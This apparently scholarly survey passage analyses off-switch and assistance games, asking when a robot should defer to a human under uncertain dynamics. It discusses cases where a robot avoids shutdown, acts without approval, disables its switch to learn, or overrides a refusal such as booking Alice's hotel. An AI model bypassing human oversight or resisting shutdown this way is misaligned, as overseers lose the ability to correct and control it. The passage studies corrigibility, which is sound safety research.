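AssistanceZero's planner calculates each next state from the true dynamics. If the dynamics were unknown, the neural network would have to predict the next state as well, and its errors would build up over each simulated sequence of moves. The game-playing program MuZero plans with a learned model, but Laidlaw and colleagues point out that it assumes the player can see everything and that the next state is never random. Neither is true for an assistant that can't see the goal or be sure of the human's next move.

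### Changing the dynamics to learn the reward

A robot that knows T may also be able to alter the dynamics the human faces, and it can learn more about her reward this way than by watching her for longer. Suppose instant coffee is worth 3 to her, but the robot doesn't know this. If the machine works half the time, she uses it, so the robot learns that v is below 5. If she always makes the best choice, the robot will learn nothing more from another thousand mornings at the same p. But suppose it can change p, for instance by cleaning the machine more or less thoroughly, and she knows the new p each time. At p = 0.25 she switches to the kettle, so v is above 2.5. At p = 0.375 she goes back to the machine, so v is below 3.75. Each well-chosen setting halves the remaining range for v, and ten of them narrow it from 10 to about 0.01.

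Kleine Büning and colleagues prove a much more general result for a human who responds optimally. For any reward, there are dynamics under which her best policy reveals that reward completely, except for its zero point and unit, which don't affect what anyone should do. These dynamics depend on the reward, so the robot can't impose them at the start, but it can use them to check any particular guess in a single episode. The result assumes that the robot's policies can create any dynamics for her, which they acknowledge is a very strong assumption.

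Their algorithm needs less power over the world:

1. The robot commits to a policy, and the human sees it and responds.
2. Her response rules out every reward under which a different response would have been better. These constraints are linear, so a standard linear program can find a reward that satisfies all of them.
3. The robot picks such a reward at random and commits to the policy that would be best if it were the true one.

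Either the new policy is good, or the human's response has a chance of ruling out the guessed reward on which the policy was based. The robot's average loss per episode therefore falls to zero, provided that every guess that leads to a bad joint policy also mispredicts some best response by the human. The proof needs this condition because the robot might otherwise never rule out a wrong guess.

In one experiment by Kleine Büning and colleagues, the human steered a cart through a 7 × 7 maze containing three prizes, worth 1, 2 and 3, while the robot unlocked two doors at each step. They compared their robot with one that saw the human respond only to its first, randomly chosen policy. After a few episodes, their robot lost much less reward per episode. The same happened in randomly generated environments with 200 states. They averaged these results over only five runs, and all the humans were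 simulated.

In another experiment, the human made random errors and the robot saw only her moves, not her whole policy. More data from a single environment did help in this case, but new environments helped more. The coffee example suggests why. If she is Boltzmann-rational, the log-odds that she picks the machine are (10p − v)/β, where β measures how erratic she is. By counting her choices at one setting of p, the robot learns this ratio, but it can't distinguish a human who nearly prefers the kettle from one who is careless. A second setting gives a second equation, which is enough to find both v and β.

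The method depends on the human knowing the dynamics she faces. If the robot lowered p to 0.25 without telling her, she would keep using the machine, believing that it worked half the time. The robot would then conclude that v was below 2.5, when it is 3.

### Doing without a model of the dynamics

In Tossou and Dimitrakakis's setting, the robot has only recordings of a demonstrator and doesn't know the dynamics. Their two algorithms assume that the demonstrator favours actions with a higher long-run value Q(s, a), and that reward and value are each weighted sums of known features of the situation.

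One algorithm looks for the reward. Along a recorded sequence, the value of each step should on average equal its reward plus the discounted value of the step that followed:

Q(s_t, a_t) ≈ R(s_t, a_t) + γ · Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})

The recorded next steps replace T. Fitting this relation to the recordings gives a fixed matrix that converts any candidate reward weights into value weights, so step 2 of the loop becomes a matrix multiplication. The algorithm then picks the reward weights that make the recorded actions most probable. With a flat prior, this is a concave problem, which a computer can solve quickly and reliably.

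The other algorithm also omits the reward and fits the values Q directly to the demonstrator's choices. It is simpler still, but Q combines what she wants with how the world works, much as U_a does in the off-switch game. To recover her reward from Q, one would have to subtract the expected value of the next state, which requires T. Suppose she always presses the left button for frothed milk, and then the manufacturer swaps the buttons. A robot that has learned only the values of the buttons will keep pressing the left one, whereas a robot that has learned she wants frothed milk will know to find out which button now makes it.

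Tossou and Dimitrakakis tested both algorithms on blackjack, on a 32 × 32 grid where 30% of moves don't go as intended, and on tic-tac-toe, where the opponent's strategy is the unknown dynamics. The rival methods all had some knowledge of the environment, but the reward-based algorithm still beat the best of them in blackjack, and the value-based one was slightly ahead on the grid when data were scarce. In tic-tac-toe, both algorithms learned to beat a random opponent more often than the expert they had watched did, and they never lost to a perfect opponent.

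The demonstrators in these tests were programs that played optimally. The recordings show what followed each action, and the algorithms assume that the demonstrator chose by values consistent with those outcomes. The algorithms therefore don't have to be given T, but they do assume that the demonstrator knows it. The tests also don't include any assistance. The robot learns from a finished set of recordings, so it never has to decide whether an experiment is worth doing.

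A robot that can see its rewards has another way to avoid modelling the world. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, where θ can change every round, both players observe the reward after each one. They measure success by *assistance regret*. Over n rounds, and for a fraction α between 0 and 1, this is

α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward actually earned).

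The human's policy in such a pair maps her preferences to actions, and the robot's maps her actions to responses. Even a small game has too many pairs to try. If the human could want any of ten recipes and each agent has four actions, there are 4^14 pairs, or about 268 million.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues make the search manageable by choosing only the robot's policy and letting the human respond as well as she can. Choosing that policy means choosing which pairs of human action and robot response to make available, and each extra pair adds less value the more there already are. Efficient algorithms for problems with this structure achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. In the decentralized version, the human runs such an algorithm, follows her part of the solution and changes her policy rarely. The robot keeps a separate record for each human action of which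 responses have worked well, and adjusts when her policy changes.

With α = 1 − 1/e (about 63%), the regret of this pair grows no faster than n^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the players agree beforehand on a code in which strings of human actions stand for robot policies, the rate improves to n^(1/2), which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. If we also ignore constants, the regret per round falls by a factor of 10 after 10,000 rounds without the code, and by a factor of 100 with it. No efficient algorithm can improve on the 63% unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses a case in which the human's actions only carry messages. With k messages, the robot can use at most k different responses. Choosing the k responses that satisfy the most preferences is the maximum coverage problem, for which beating 1 − 1/e is known to be NP-hard.

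The robot in this game never sees θ, even after the round, so it cannot work out what a different response would have earned. It needs to know only its own possible actions and the rewards it observes. The reward already reflects what an action does to the world, so a robot with an unfamiliar espresso machine could learn which of two buttons to press after each gesture without finding out what either button does. The human has to know what every pair of actions would have earned, including pairs nobody tried. In the terms of the extended assistance game, only the human knows φ. The robot does have the advantage of learning from its rewards, which a robot in CIRL can't use to learn about θ.

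The guarantees require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play starts. If each preference can depend on how the players have behaved so far, there are games in which no learning algorithm does well. In one such game, with two messages and three preferences, regret measured against the full optimum is at least n/6. That is a worst case, but in a kitchen, what the person wants today often depends on what she and the assistant cooked yesterday, and the guarantees do not cover this.

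### What each method still takes as known

| Work | The dynamics | How the human chooses | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fern and colleagues | Known | Unknown, but probably close to optimal under the known dynamics | Her goal and her policy |
| Kleine Büning and colleagues | Known to both players | Optimally, or with random errors of unknown size | The reward |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Known | As a model built from recordings predicts | Her goal and her next move |
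| Tossou and Dimitrakakis | Unknown and never estimated | By values that fit the true dynamics, with random errors | The reward, or the values of actions |
| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | No state carries over between rounds | By a prescribed learning algorithm, knowing all the rewards | Which response pays after each human action |

None of these methods has the robot estimate T, so none carries out all four steps of the loop. They also don't allow for a human who is wrong about the dynamics, except to the extent that a model fitted to her behaviour happens to reproduce her mistakes.

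None of these models includes an off switch, and the measures used (user effort, regret and blocks placed) do not show whether a robot would let someone shut it down. The closest behavior is the response to correction. When AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. It treated her action as evidence about the goal, just as the robot in the off-switch game treats the human's decision, but she could not stop it altogether.

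The reward used to train one of the modified PPO assistants could work against deference. To reduce the noise, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They warn in a footnote that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant may have an incentive to stop the human from acting so that it can place the blocks instead.

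## Waiting for approval of an action whose effects are uncertain

The off-switch game can include unknown dynamics with the same rules, because U_a can depend on the dynamics parameter φ as well as the reward parameter θ. Whether the robot still has reason to wait for the human depends on what she knows about φ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues touch on this in the footnote about differing information. They point out that even a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly could need an off switch, because it might lack some key fact about the world that the human has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous.

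In the two-button coffee machine example, the robot is about to press the left button. It gives probability 0.9 to the button making milky coffee (φ = 1) and 0.1 to black coffee (φ = 0), and it knows that the human values milky coffee at +4 and black coffee at −6. Pressing at once has an expected value of 3.6 − 0.6 = 3.0. A human who knows the machine will allow the press only if φ = 1, so deferring has an expected value of 3.6 and Δ is 0.6. The robot gains by waiting even though it already knows her tastes. If she knows no more about the buttons than the robot does, she will allow the press in either case, and Δ is 0.

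According to the paper's summary, the robot has an incentive to defer because it is uncertain about the human's preferences and she is good at acting on them. Uncertainty about a coffee machine gives the robot the same incentive, provided that the human can resolve it.

### When both her taste and the button are uncertain

Suppose the robot is also unsure of the human's taste. It gives probability 0.8 to the milk drinker just described and 0.2 to a black-coffee drinker with the opposite values, −6 for milky coffee and +4 for black. Pressing the button produces the right coffee with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so acting at once is worth 0.74 × 4 − 0.26 × 6 = 1.4. The human knows her own taste and makes the best choice given her beliefs, and the robot knows what she believes about the button.

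| Her belief about the left button | Who allows the press | Value of deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows what it does | Anyone who will like the result | 2.96 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 that it makes milky coffee, like the robot | Milk drinkers | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | Nobody | 0 | −1.4 |
| 0.1 | Black-coffee drinkers | −1.0 | −2.4 |

A human who shares the robot's belief can still tell it something useful, because her decision reveals her taste. Her ignorance of what the button does reduces Δ by 0.56. If she instead assigns milky coffee a probability of only 0.1, the robot expects her to block the press when it would probably please her and allow it when it would probably give her a coffee she dislikes. The robot then does better by not asking, even though she is perfectly rational and knows exactly what she wants.

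The human's belief doesn't have to be accurate for deference to work. A milk drinker allows the press whenever she assigns milky coffee a probability of at least 0.6, and a black-coffee drinker blocks it whenever she assigns milky coffee more than 0.4. A human who believes 0.6 is therefore as useful to the robot as one who believes 0.9. Just below 0.6, though, milk drinkers start to block the press, and Δ drops from 1.0 to −1.4. If the robot doesn't know which belief she holds, it has to average Δ over the possibilities. If she shares the robot's belief with probability r and otherwise assigns milky coffee 0.1, the average is 3.4r − 2.4, which is positive only if r is above about 0.71.

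### The theorem with her estimate in place of U_a

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not state a version of the off-switch theorem for a human who has only an estimate of U_a, but their proof is easy to extend. Let I be everything she knows when she decides, and let

W = E[U_a | I]

be the expected value of the action given I, calculated from the robot's prior. If she allows the action exactly when W ≥ 0, deferring is worth E[max(W, 0)]. Since max(W, 0) is never less than W and never less than 0, its average is at least E[W], which equals E[U_a], and at least 0. Therefore Δ ≥ 0, and

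Δ = min{ E[W | W > 0]·Pr(W > 0), E[−W | W < 0]·Pr(W < 0) }.

This is the original formula with W in place of U_a. Δ is strictly positive if the robot assigns nonzero probability to both positive and negative values of W. In the second row of the table, W is 3.0 for a milk drinker and −5.0 for a black-coffee drinker, and Δ is the smaller of 2.4 and 1.0.

The human needs to reach the decision that the robot would reach if it had her information. She can do this without knowing φ or being sure of her own θ. She may fail to do it because she started from a different prior, as in the last two rows of the table, or because the robot knows something she doesn't. In the second case, even a robot helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown, according to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024).

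For a human whose beliefs differ from the robot's, the most convenient tool comes from Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They allow the robot any belief about U_a, where the original paper's analysis of human error assumed a normal distribution, and they let the human's chance of a mistake depend on whether the action is good or harmful. The value of deferring is then

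Pr(U_a ≥ 0)·g·e₊ + Pr(U_a < 0)·h·e₋,

where g is the probability that she allows a good action, h is the probability that she allows a harmful one, and e₊ and e₋ are the average values of good and harmful actions. (The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in the last term, but the proof has the right one.) A human who shares the robot's belief about the button allows about 97% of good presses and 31% of harmful ones. One who gives milky coffee 0.1 allows 3% of the good ones and 69% of the harmful ones. Deferring beats acting at once when the harm she blocks outweighs the good she blocks. In the first case, she blocks an expected harm of 1.08 and an expected good of 0.08. In the second, she blocks a harm of 0.48 and a good of 2.88.

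Wängberg and colleagues model human error as a rational player who sometimes maximizes the opposite of her real utility. This fits the mistake here well, because a milk drinker who mixes up the buttons makes the same choice as a black-coffee drinker who knows which is which. But the model obscures the cause of the mistake. Explaining the machine would correct the milk drinker's error but wouldn't help someone who really did act against her own interests.

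A model can also rule out such mistakes by definition. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, describe a human with preferences over *acts*, which specify an outcome for each state of the world. Their example is a risotto, with one recipe if the ingredients are good and another if they are bad. The robot's payoff is the value the human places on the whole act. A false belief about the ingredients therefore seems to count as part of what she wants, and the robot could score well with a risotto that disappoints her.

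### Uncertainty that nobody can resolve

A version with normal distributions shows how Δ varies with the amount of uncertainty. Let U_a = X + Y, with X and Y independent. X could be how much the human wants a coffee now, and Y the effect of an ageing machine that may or may not leak over the counter. She observes X before she decides, but not Y. X has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and Y has mean 0. Her estimate W is then simply X, and

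Δ = s·n(m/s) − |m|·N(−|m|/s),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of W, and n and N are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

With m = 1 and s = 1, Δ is about 0.08. The standard deviation of Y doesn't appear in the formula, so the robot's incentive to defer is the same whether it is almost certain that the machine won't leak or has no idea. Suppose Y has a standard deviation of about 1.7, so that U_a has a standard deviation of 2. If the human can inspect the machine and observe Y as well, s becomes 2 and Δ rises to about 0.40. If her inspection removes only half the variance of Y, s is about 1.6 and Δ is about 0.25.

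Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a more uncertain robot has a stronger incentive to preserve its off switch. This is true in their game because the human knows U_a, so she can resolve all of the robot's uncertainty. When the dynamics are also uncertain, only the uncertainty she can resolve gives the robot a reason to defer. For example, making a robot less sure of how a kitchen works would not make it more willing to wait for a human who seems to it equally unsure.

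Unwarranted uncertainty reduces the value the robot produces even in the original game. In the paper's simulations, the robot gets a noisy observation of what a customer wants, and it produces the most value on average when its uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian posterior. Uncertainty beyond that raises Δ but lowers the value, and the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

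They also prove a formula that separates the benefit of the human's judgment from the cost of her interference. If U_a is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U_a)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is the robot's expected loss if the switch went off at random. When the human sees only X and U_a has a standard deviation of 2, the two terms are about 0.24 and 0.16, and their difference is the 0.08 found above.

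The human in this case errs often, usually by allowing a harmful action. She allows an action worth −2 about 61% of the time, whereas the Boltzmann-rational human allows any harmful action less than half the time. Her errors still cannot make Δ negative, because the robot would make the same errors if it had her information.

### Deferring is not the same as learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their argument "exactly analogous" to the theorem that information never has negative expected value. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, takes the analogy apart. The theorem, in the form that Good proved in 1967, is

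Σ p(e)·max_f E[f | e] ≥ max_f E[f],

where e ranges over the things an agent might learn and f over the actions available to it. The right-hand side is the value of choosing now, and the left-hand side is the value of learning e and then choosing from the same actions. A robot that defers does not get to choose again. It does what the human decides, so deferring gives it information and takes away its options at the same time.

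The value of hearing the human's answer can differ greatly from the value of deferring to her, as it does when she has the buttons the wrong way round. If the robot could hear her answer and then choose freely, it would press the button when she said no and stop when she said yes. That is worth 2.4, a gain of 1.0 over acting at once. The robot gains the same amount from a human who shares its belief, because the answer reveals the human's taste equally well in both cases. But deferring to the human who has the buttons the wrong way round has a Δ of −2.4.

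Neth's own example involves much smaller errors. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and it thinks the value to her is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to her is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. Neth supposes that her answer is wrong with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Deferring is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. At ε = 2%, it would book even after she refused, because her refusal is more likely to be a mistake than it would be if the assistant had real doubts about whether she would like the hotel.

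The 1.2% figure depends on the example, as Neth recognizes. The less confident the assistant is, the more error it would tolerate. Neth takes the hotel story from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, whose version has values between −40 and 60. If Alice makes the same kind of error with probability ε, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε and booking is worth 10, so the assistant should still ask even if she is wrong 30% of the time.

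Neth lists a noisy channel, lying, self-deception and strategic behaviour as reasons for a misleading answer. A false belief about the dynamics can also cause one. Unlike with a noisy channel, asking again doesn't help, because Alice will still hold the false belief and give the same answer.

### The other premises

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Neth points out that agents using some well-studied alternatives sometimes prefer not to learn, even when learning is free. Some of these agents give extra weight to bad outcomes, and others use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Designers might want a robot to reason in these ways, especially about an unfamiliar machine, when it has no good basis for a precise probability.

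This objection has little force in the original off-switch game. The human there knows U_a, so deferring yields the better of U_a and 0 in every case. Any robot that avoids options that are sometimes worse and never better will therefore defer, whatever its attitude to risk. Neth acknowledges something close to this in a footnote, saying that aversion to information matters if the robot decides for itself after hearing the human's answer, and that misleading signals matter if the answer takes effect automatically.

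The objection applies again when the dynamics are unknown. Suppose the human shares the robot's belief about the button, and the button in fact makes black coffee. If she drinks coffee with milk, she allows the press and gets −6, so switching off would have been better. If she drinks black coffee, she blocks a coffee she would have liked, so acting at once would have been better. For a robot that ranks options by their worst outcome, acting and deferring both score −6 and switching off scores 0, so it switches itself off. If she knew what the button did, the worst outcome of deferring would be 0.

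Another premise is that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that a real AI system could not be certain of this, because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, and so is approximating it in general. If there is any chance, however small, that the agent will fail to update correctly, then there is some situation in which it should refuse free information. His argument doesn't establish how often such situations arise. If the human's decision takes effect automatically, the robot doesn't need to update after it defers, but it still needs a sound belief to decide whether to defer.

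Simulations by Benavoli and colleagues suggest that approximate beliefs can be good enough for deciding when to defer. In 1,000 simulated games, robots estimated a human's utility from 30 noisy preferences. Robots using three approximations of the Bayesian posterior made similar decisions, while a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred. These robots had no uncertainty about their own updating, however, so the simulations do not test Neth's claim directly.

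The theorem also requires the information to be free. Benavoli and colleagues show that if asking has any cost, a robot that is certain of the human's utility will never defer, even to a rational human. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) separates the cost of asking (c_ask) from the cost of stepping in (c_ov), which the human incurs only when she corrects the robot. With those costs, Δ in the coffee example falls to 1.56 − c_ask − 0.26·c_ov if she knows the machine, because she steps in 26% of the time. In that case, asking could still be worthwhile for the robot even if each question cost 1. In the normal example, where Δ is 0.08, a cost of 0.1 would stop it asking. Neth notes that the proposal itself might change what Alice wants, which is another way the information can fail to be free.

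Finally, the off-switch game gives the robot no other source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name this as an important limitation, because a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on how the robot gets its information, as well as on how well calibrated it is. The robot can often learn about the dynamics easily without the human, for instance by running the machine with an empty cup. If it could disable the switch and find out what the button does, but not how the human takes her coffee, that would be worth 1.8, less than the 2.4 from deferring to a human who shares its belief. If it could find out both, disabling the switch would be worth 2.96, and it would prefer to do so.

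### Should a robot defer when it expects to lose by it?

Neth reports a referee's objection that it may seem right for the robot not to defer if the human is likely to be wrong, and accepts part of it. A robot with a sensible prior that overrules a probable mistake is behaving reasonably. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right reward function. If deference depends on the prior, they have to specify the right prior instead, which is presumably just as hard.

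In the coffee example, the robot doesn't ask the human because it assigns milky coffee a probability of 0.9, while she assigns it 0.1. If she is right, acting at once is worth −3.4 and deferring is worth 0.6, since only black-coffee drinkers allow the press and they will probably like the result. The robot goes ahead whether she is mistaken or it is, because it makes the same calculation in both cases.

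Another referee asked whether failures to defer might be so rare that they hardly matter. Neth replies that a single failure could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and that people send misleading signals about their preferences all the time. This establishes his main claim, that deference is not guaranteed. It is weaker evidence that failures would be common, because he has no estimate of how often a robot's confidence would outweigh its trust in a human's answer. He also doesn't think designers could solve the problem by having the robot ignore the possibility of misleading answers, because a robot that modeled people so poorly would do badly at many of the tasks they want it for.

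He concludes that strong assumptions about the robot yield a proof of deference that may not apply to real systems, while weaker assumptions apply more widely but prove little. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate goal, ranked above the task, instead of deriving it from the value of information. The robot therefore waits even when acting would yield a higher expected reward. The paper states that this keeps the robot responsive to people but does not guarantee good results.

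Whether the robot should defer depends on who is more likely to be right about the dynamics. In the coffee example, the human assigns milky coffee a probability of 0.1. If the robot's belief is correct, always deferring to her yields −1.0, while pressing the button yields 1.4. If her belief is correct, deferring yields 0.6 and pressing the button yields −3.4. A designer should want the robot to defer if the probability that the human is right is above 0.625, to press the button if it is below about 0.29, and to switch itself off if it is in between.

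## Off-switch games in which human and robot know different facts

Suppose the robot spends the night trying out the espresso machine and learns what the left button does. The human doesn't know this, but only she knows how she takes her coffee. The proof that a robot never loses by deferring no longer applies, because she can't always reach the decision the robot would reach if it had her information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues model such cases in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*.

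### The definition of the game

The game has four parts:

- a set of possible states x, which cover everything that affects the payoff, including the human's preferences;
- a prior over the states, which both players know;
- an *observation structure*, which lists what each player might observe and gives the joint probability of the two observations in each state;
- two payoffs, u_a(x) if the action goes ahead and u_o(x) if it doesn't.

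Chance draws x and gives each player an observation. The players then move as in the original off-switch game, which is the special case where the human observes U_a, the robot observes nothing, and u_o is 0.

A policy for the robot assigns one of its three moves to each thing it might observe, and a policy for the human assigns "allow" or "switch off" to each thing she might observe. An *optimal policy pair* has the highest expected payoff of all pairs. Choosing moves at random never improves on the best such pair, so with two possible observations each there are only 3² × 2² = 36 pairs to compare. The number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of possible observations, and Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair reaches a given expected payoff is NP-complete.

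### The File Deletion Game

In their main example, a human wants a robot's help with deleting some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with even odds, and only she knows which. The robot has code that works on only one of the versions, again with even odds, and only the robot knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
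|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system. Legacy code on the newer system fails without doing damage.

If the robot always defers, the human has to decide without knowing which code the robot has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she blocks it. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she allows it. The expected payoff is 1.

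Suppose the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern, while the human keeps the same rule. The four equally likely cases then yield 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 7/4. This is the only optimal pair of policies. If both players knew everything, they would average 2.

The deference incentive Δ now depends on what the robot has seen. Given the human's rule, legacy code is worth 1 if the robot runs it and −1/2 if the robot defers, so Δ is −1.5. Modern code is worth 0 if the robot runs it and 2.5 if the robot defers, so Δ is 2.5. The human reasons perfectly in both cases. Her rule would block legacy code on version 1.0, where it works, because blocking is the right choice for modern code, which would crash her computer.

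### Putting the dynamics into the hidden state

The type of code is fixed and determines what running the code does on each version. In terms of the extended assistance game, the code type is the dynamics parameter φ, and the version is part of the world state s. The File Deletion Game is therefore already an off-switch game in which only the robot knows the dynamics.

To cover unknown dynamics in general, let the hidden state be x = (s, θ, φ) and let

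u_a(x) = Σ T_φ(s′ | s, a)·V(s′; θ),

with u_o(x) as the value of doing nothing. Garber and colleagues don't take this step. They do show that their game is a special case of a *partially observable assistance game*, in which each player sees only part of the state. That larger model includes transition dynamics, but they note that the dynamics are unimportant when the game lasts a single step. Since their results hold for any finite set of states and any payoffs, they apply to this choice of x without change.

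The coffee machine example can have the same payoffs as the files example. Suppose a black-coffee drinker values black coffee at +3 and milky coffee at −5, while a milk drinker values them at −1 and +5. The human is equally likely to be either kind of drinker, and the left button is equally likely to make either kind of coffee. A robot that tried the machine overnight should press the left button without asking if it makes black coffee, but ask first if it makes milky coffee. What the robot has learned about the dynamics therefore determines whether the human gets to use the off switch.

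### When one player can take the whole decision

A player's observation is *redundant* if it gives no information about x beyond what the other player has observed. Garber and colleagues prove that if the robot's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the robot always defers. They also prove that if the human's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the robot never defers.

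In the first case, the robot's observation is only a noisy version of the human's. If the robot saw the human's observation instead, both would know the same things, so the human could make the best decision alone and the robot could always defer. Replacing that observation with the noisy one cannot raise the best achievable payoff. A robot that always defers doesn't use what it observes, so its policy still achieves the same payoff and remains optimal.

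Neither player has to know the whole state for this to work. If both players see s, the result settles most of the cases of unknown dynamics:

| Who knows φ | Who knows θ | What the robot can do without loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the human | Only the human | Always defer |
| Neither | Only the human | Always defer |
| Only the robot | Only the human | Depends on the payoffs and on what it has learned |
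| Only the robot | Both | Never defer |

A robot gains nothing from the human's approval if it knows what she likes and has learned how the machine works without her knowing. The File Deletion Game and its coffee version belong in the third row.

### Informing the human, or keeping the robot ignorant

Telling the human more does not always make a robot defer more, and neither does letting the robot know less, although the two extremes suggest that both would. Garber and colleagues give an example of each failure.

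In the first, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the robot's code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely, and again only the robot sees the type:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, she allows the code on 2.0 and blocks it otherwise. The robot's best policy is then to defer with either code, which gives an expected payoff of 1. If she sees the full version number, she can improve the result for code B by allowing it on 1.1 as well and blocking it only on 1.0. But the same rule applied to code A would block the run worth +1 and allow the one worth −2. The robot therefore runs code A without asking and defers only with code B, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. If it deferred with both, their best expected payoff would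 be 7/6.

In the second counterexample, a robot offers to fix a programmer's bugs and may introduce new ones. She is a novice or an expert, which only she knows, and the robot sees how many bugs there are. The six combinations are equally likely:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

A robot that can tell all three levels apart acts alone when there are many bugs, since either programmer gains, and defers otherwise. When it defers, the novice accepts and the expert declines. The robot's policy yields a payoff of 11/6, the highest possible. If the robot can't distinguish "some" from "many", acting alone in both cases means the expert loses 1 when there are some bugs, but deferring in both means she misses the gain of 2 when there are many. So the robot acts alone in both, and the payoff falls to 5/3. The less informed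 robot defers in a third of cases, compared with two thirds for the better informed one.

In both examples, each pair of policies lets the action through in some set of states, and the players' observations limit which sets they can achieve. New information makes more sets achievable, and the best one may require the robot to defer more or less than before.

The best achievable payoff, unlike deference, never falls when the players' observations become more informative, in the sense that adding noise to each player's new observation separately could reproduce the old ones. (The noise may depend on a shared random draw.) The payoff can fall if the new observations are more informative only when combined. Suppose the action is worth 2 if two hidden coins differ and −1 if they match. If the human learns only whether the coins differ and the robot sees nothing, their best payoff is 1. If each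 player instead sees one coin, their best payoff is 3/4, even though the two observations together reveal whether the coins differ.

The bug-fixing example adds to an earlier result about unknown dynamics, that making a robot less sure how a kitchen works can make it less willing to wait.

### Letting them talk first

Garber and colleagues let the players share private knowledge by adding a round in which each sends a message before anyone moves. The messages themselves don't affect the payoffs. Allowing more possible messages never lowers the best payoff. If the robot has enough messages to report everything it has observed, it can always defer to the human without lowering the payoff, because she will then know everything it knows. In the coffee example, it would tell her what the button does and let her choose, for a payoff of 2. If instead the human can report everything she has observed,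 the robot never needs to defer.

A robot that can report only part of what it knows may defer less than one that can't speak at all. Take this game, in which the human sees the row, the robot sees the column, and all twelve combinations are equally likely:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

A silent robot does best by always deferring. The human allows the action only in row 4, for an expected payoff of 30/12. With two messages, the robot can tell her which of A and B it has seen, defer in both, and act alone on C, which earns 39/12. Deferring on C as well would mean using one message for two columns, which earns at most 38/12. With a third message the robot goes back to always deferring and earns 43/12. (In the numbers the paper prints, the last column is equivalent to −1, −1, +1 and +10. Always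 deferring then does equally well with two messages, and the values above break the tie.)

The effect can be arbitrarily large. Only the product of a column's probability and its payoffs matters, so one can make A and B very rare and raise their payoffs to match. With a single extra message, the robot then goes from always deferring to almost never deferring. A robot with two warning lights and three kinds of fault to report could be in this situation.

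Restricting what the human can say may also reduce deference. In the next game, the human sees a number, the robot sees a letter, and all twenty combinations are equally likely:

| Robot sees | Human sees 1 | Human sees 2 | Human sees 3 | Human sees 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +10 | −30 | +10 | −30 |
| A | +1 | +1 | −30 | −30 |
| B | +1 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| C | −30 | −30 | +1 | +1 |
| D | −30 | −30 | +1 | −30 |

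If the human can't speak, the players do best by pursuing only the two +10 payoffs. The robot defers on X and switches itself off on every other letter, and the human allows the action if her number is 1 or 3. Their average payoff is 1. If she can first tell the robot whether her number is above 2, they can get every positive payoff and avoid every loss. Their average payoff rises to 1.3, and the robot defers 40% of the time instead of 20%.

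However, a robot that defers less may be switching itself off more often, as the robot with the silent human does. That robot never acts alone, whereas the robot that hears from her acts alone 20% of the time.

### A human who reads nothing into being asked

In an optimal pair, the robot's decision to defer can give the human information. In the File Deletion Game, she can infer that the code is modern whenever the robot defers. Real people may not reason this way, so Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores the inference and allows the action whenever its average value, given only what she has observed, is positive. Her policy and the robot's best response are both easy to compute. The results of the version-number example, the bug-fixing example and the File Deletion Game are the same with this human, because her rule is already optimal in all of them.

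She does lose one protection, which is that more information can now make the outcome worse. Consider this game with six equally likely combinations:

| | Robot sees A | Robot sees B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Row 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Row 3 | −4 | −4 |

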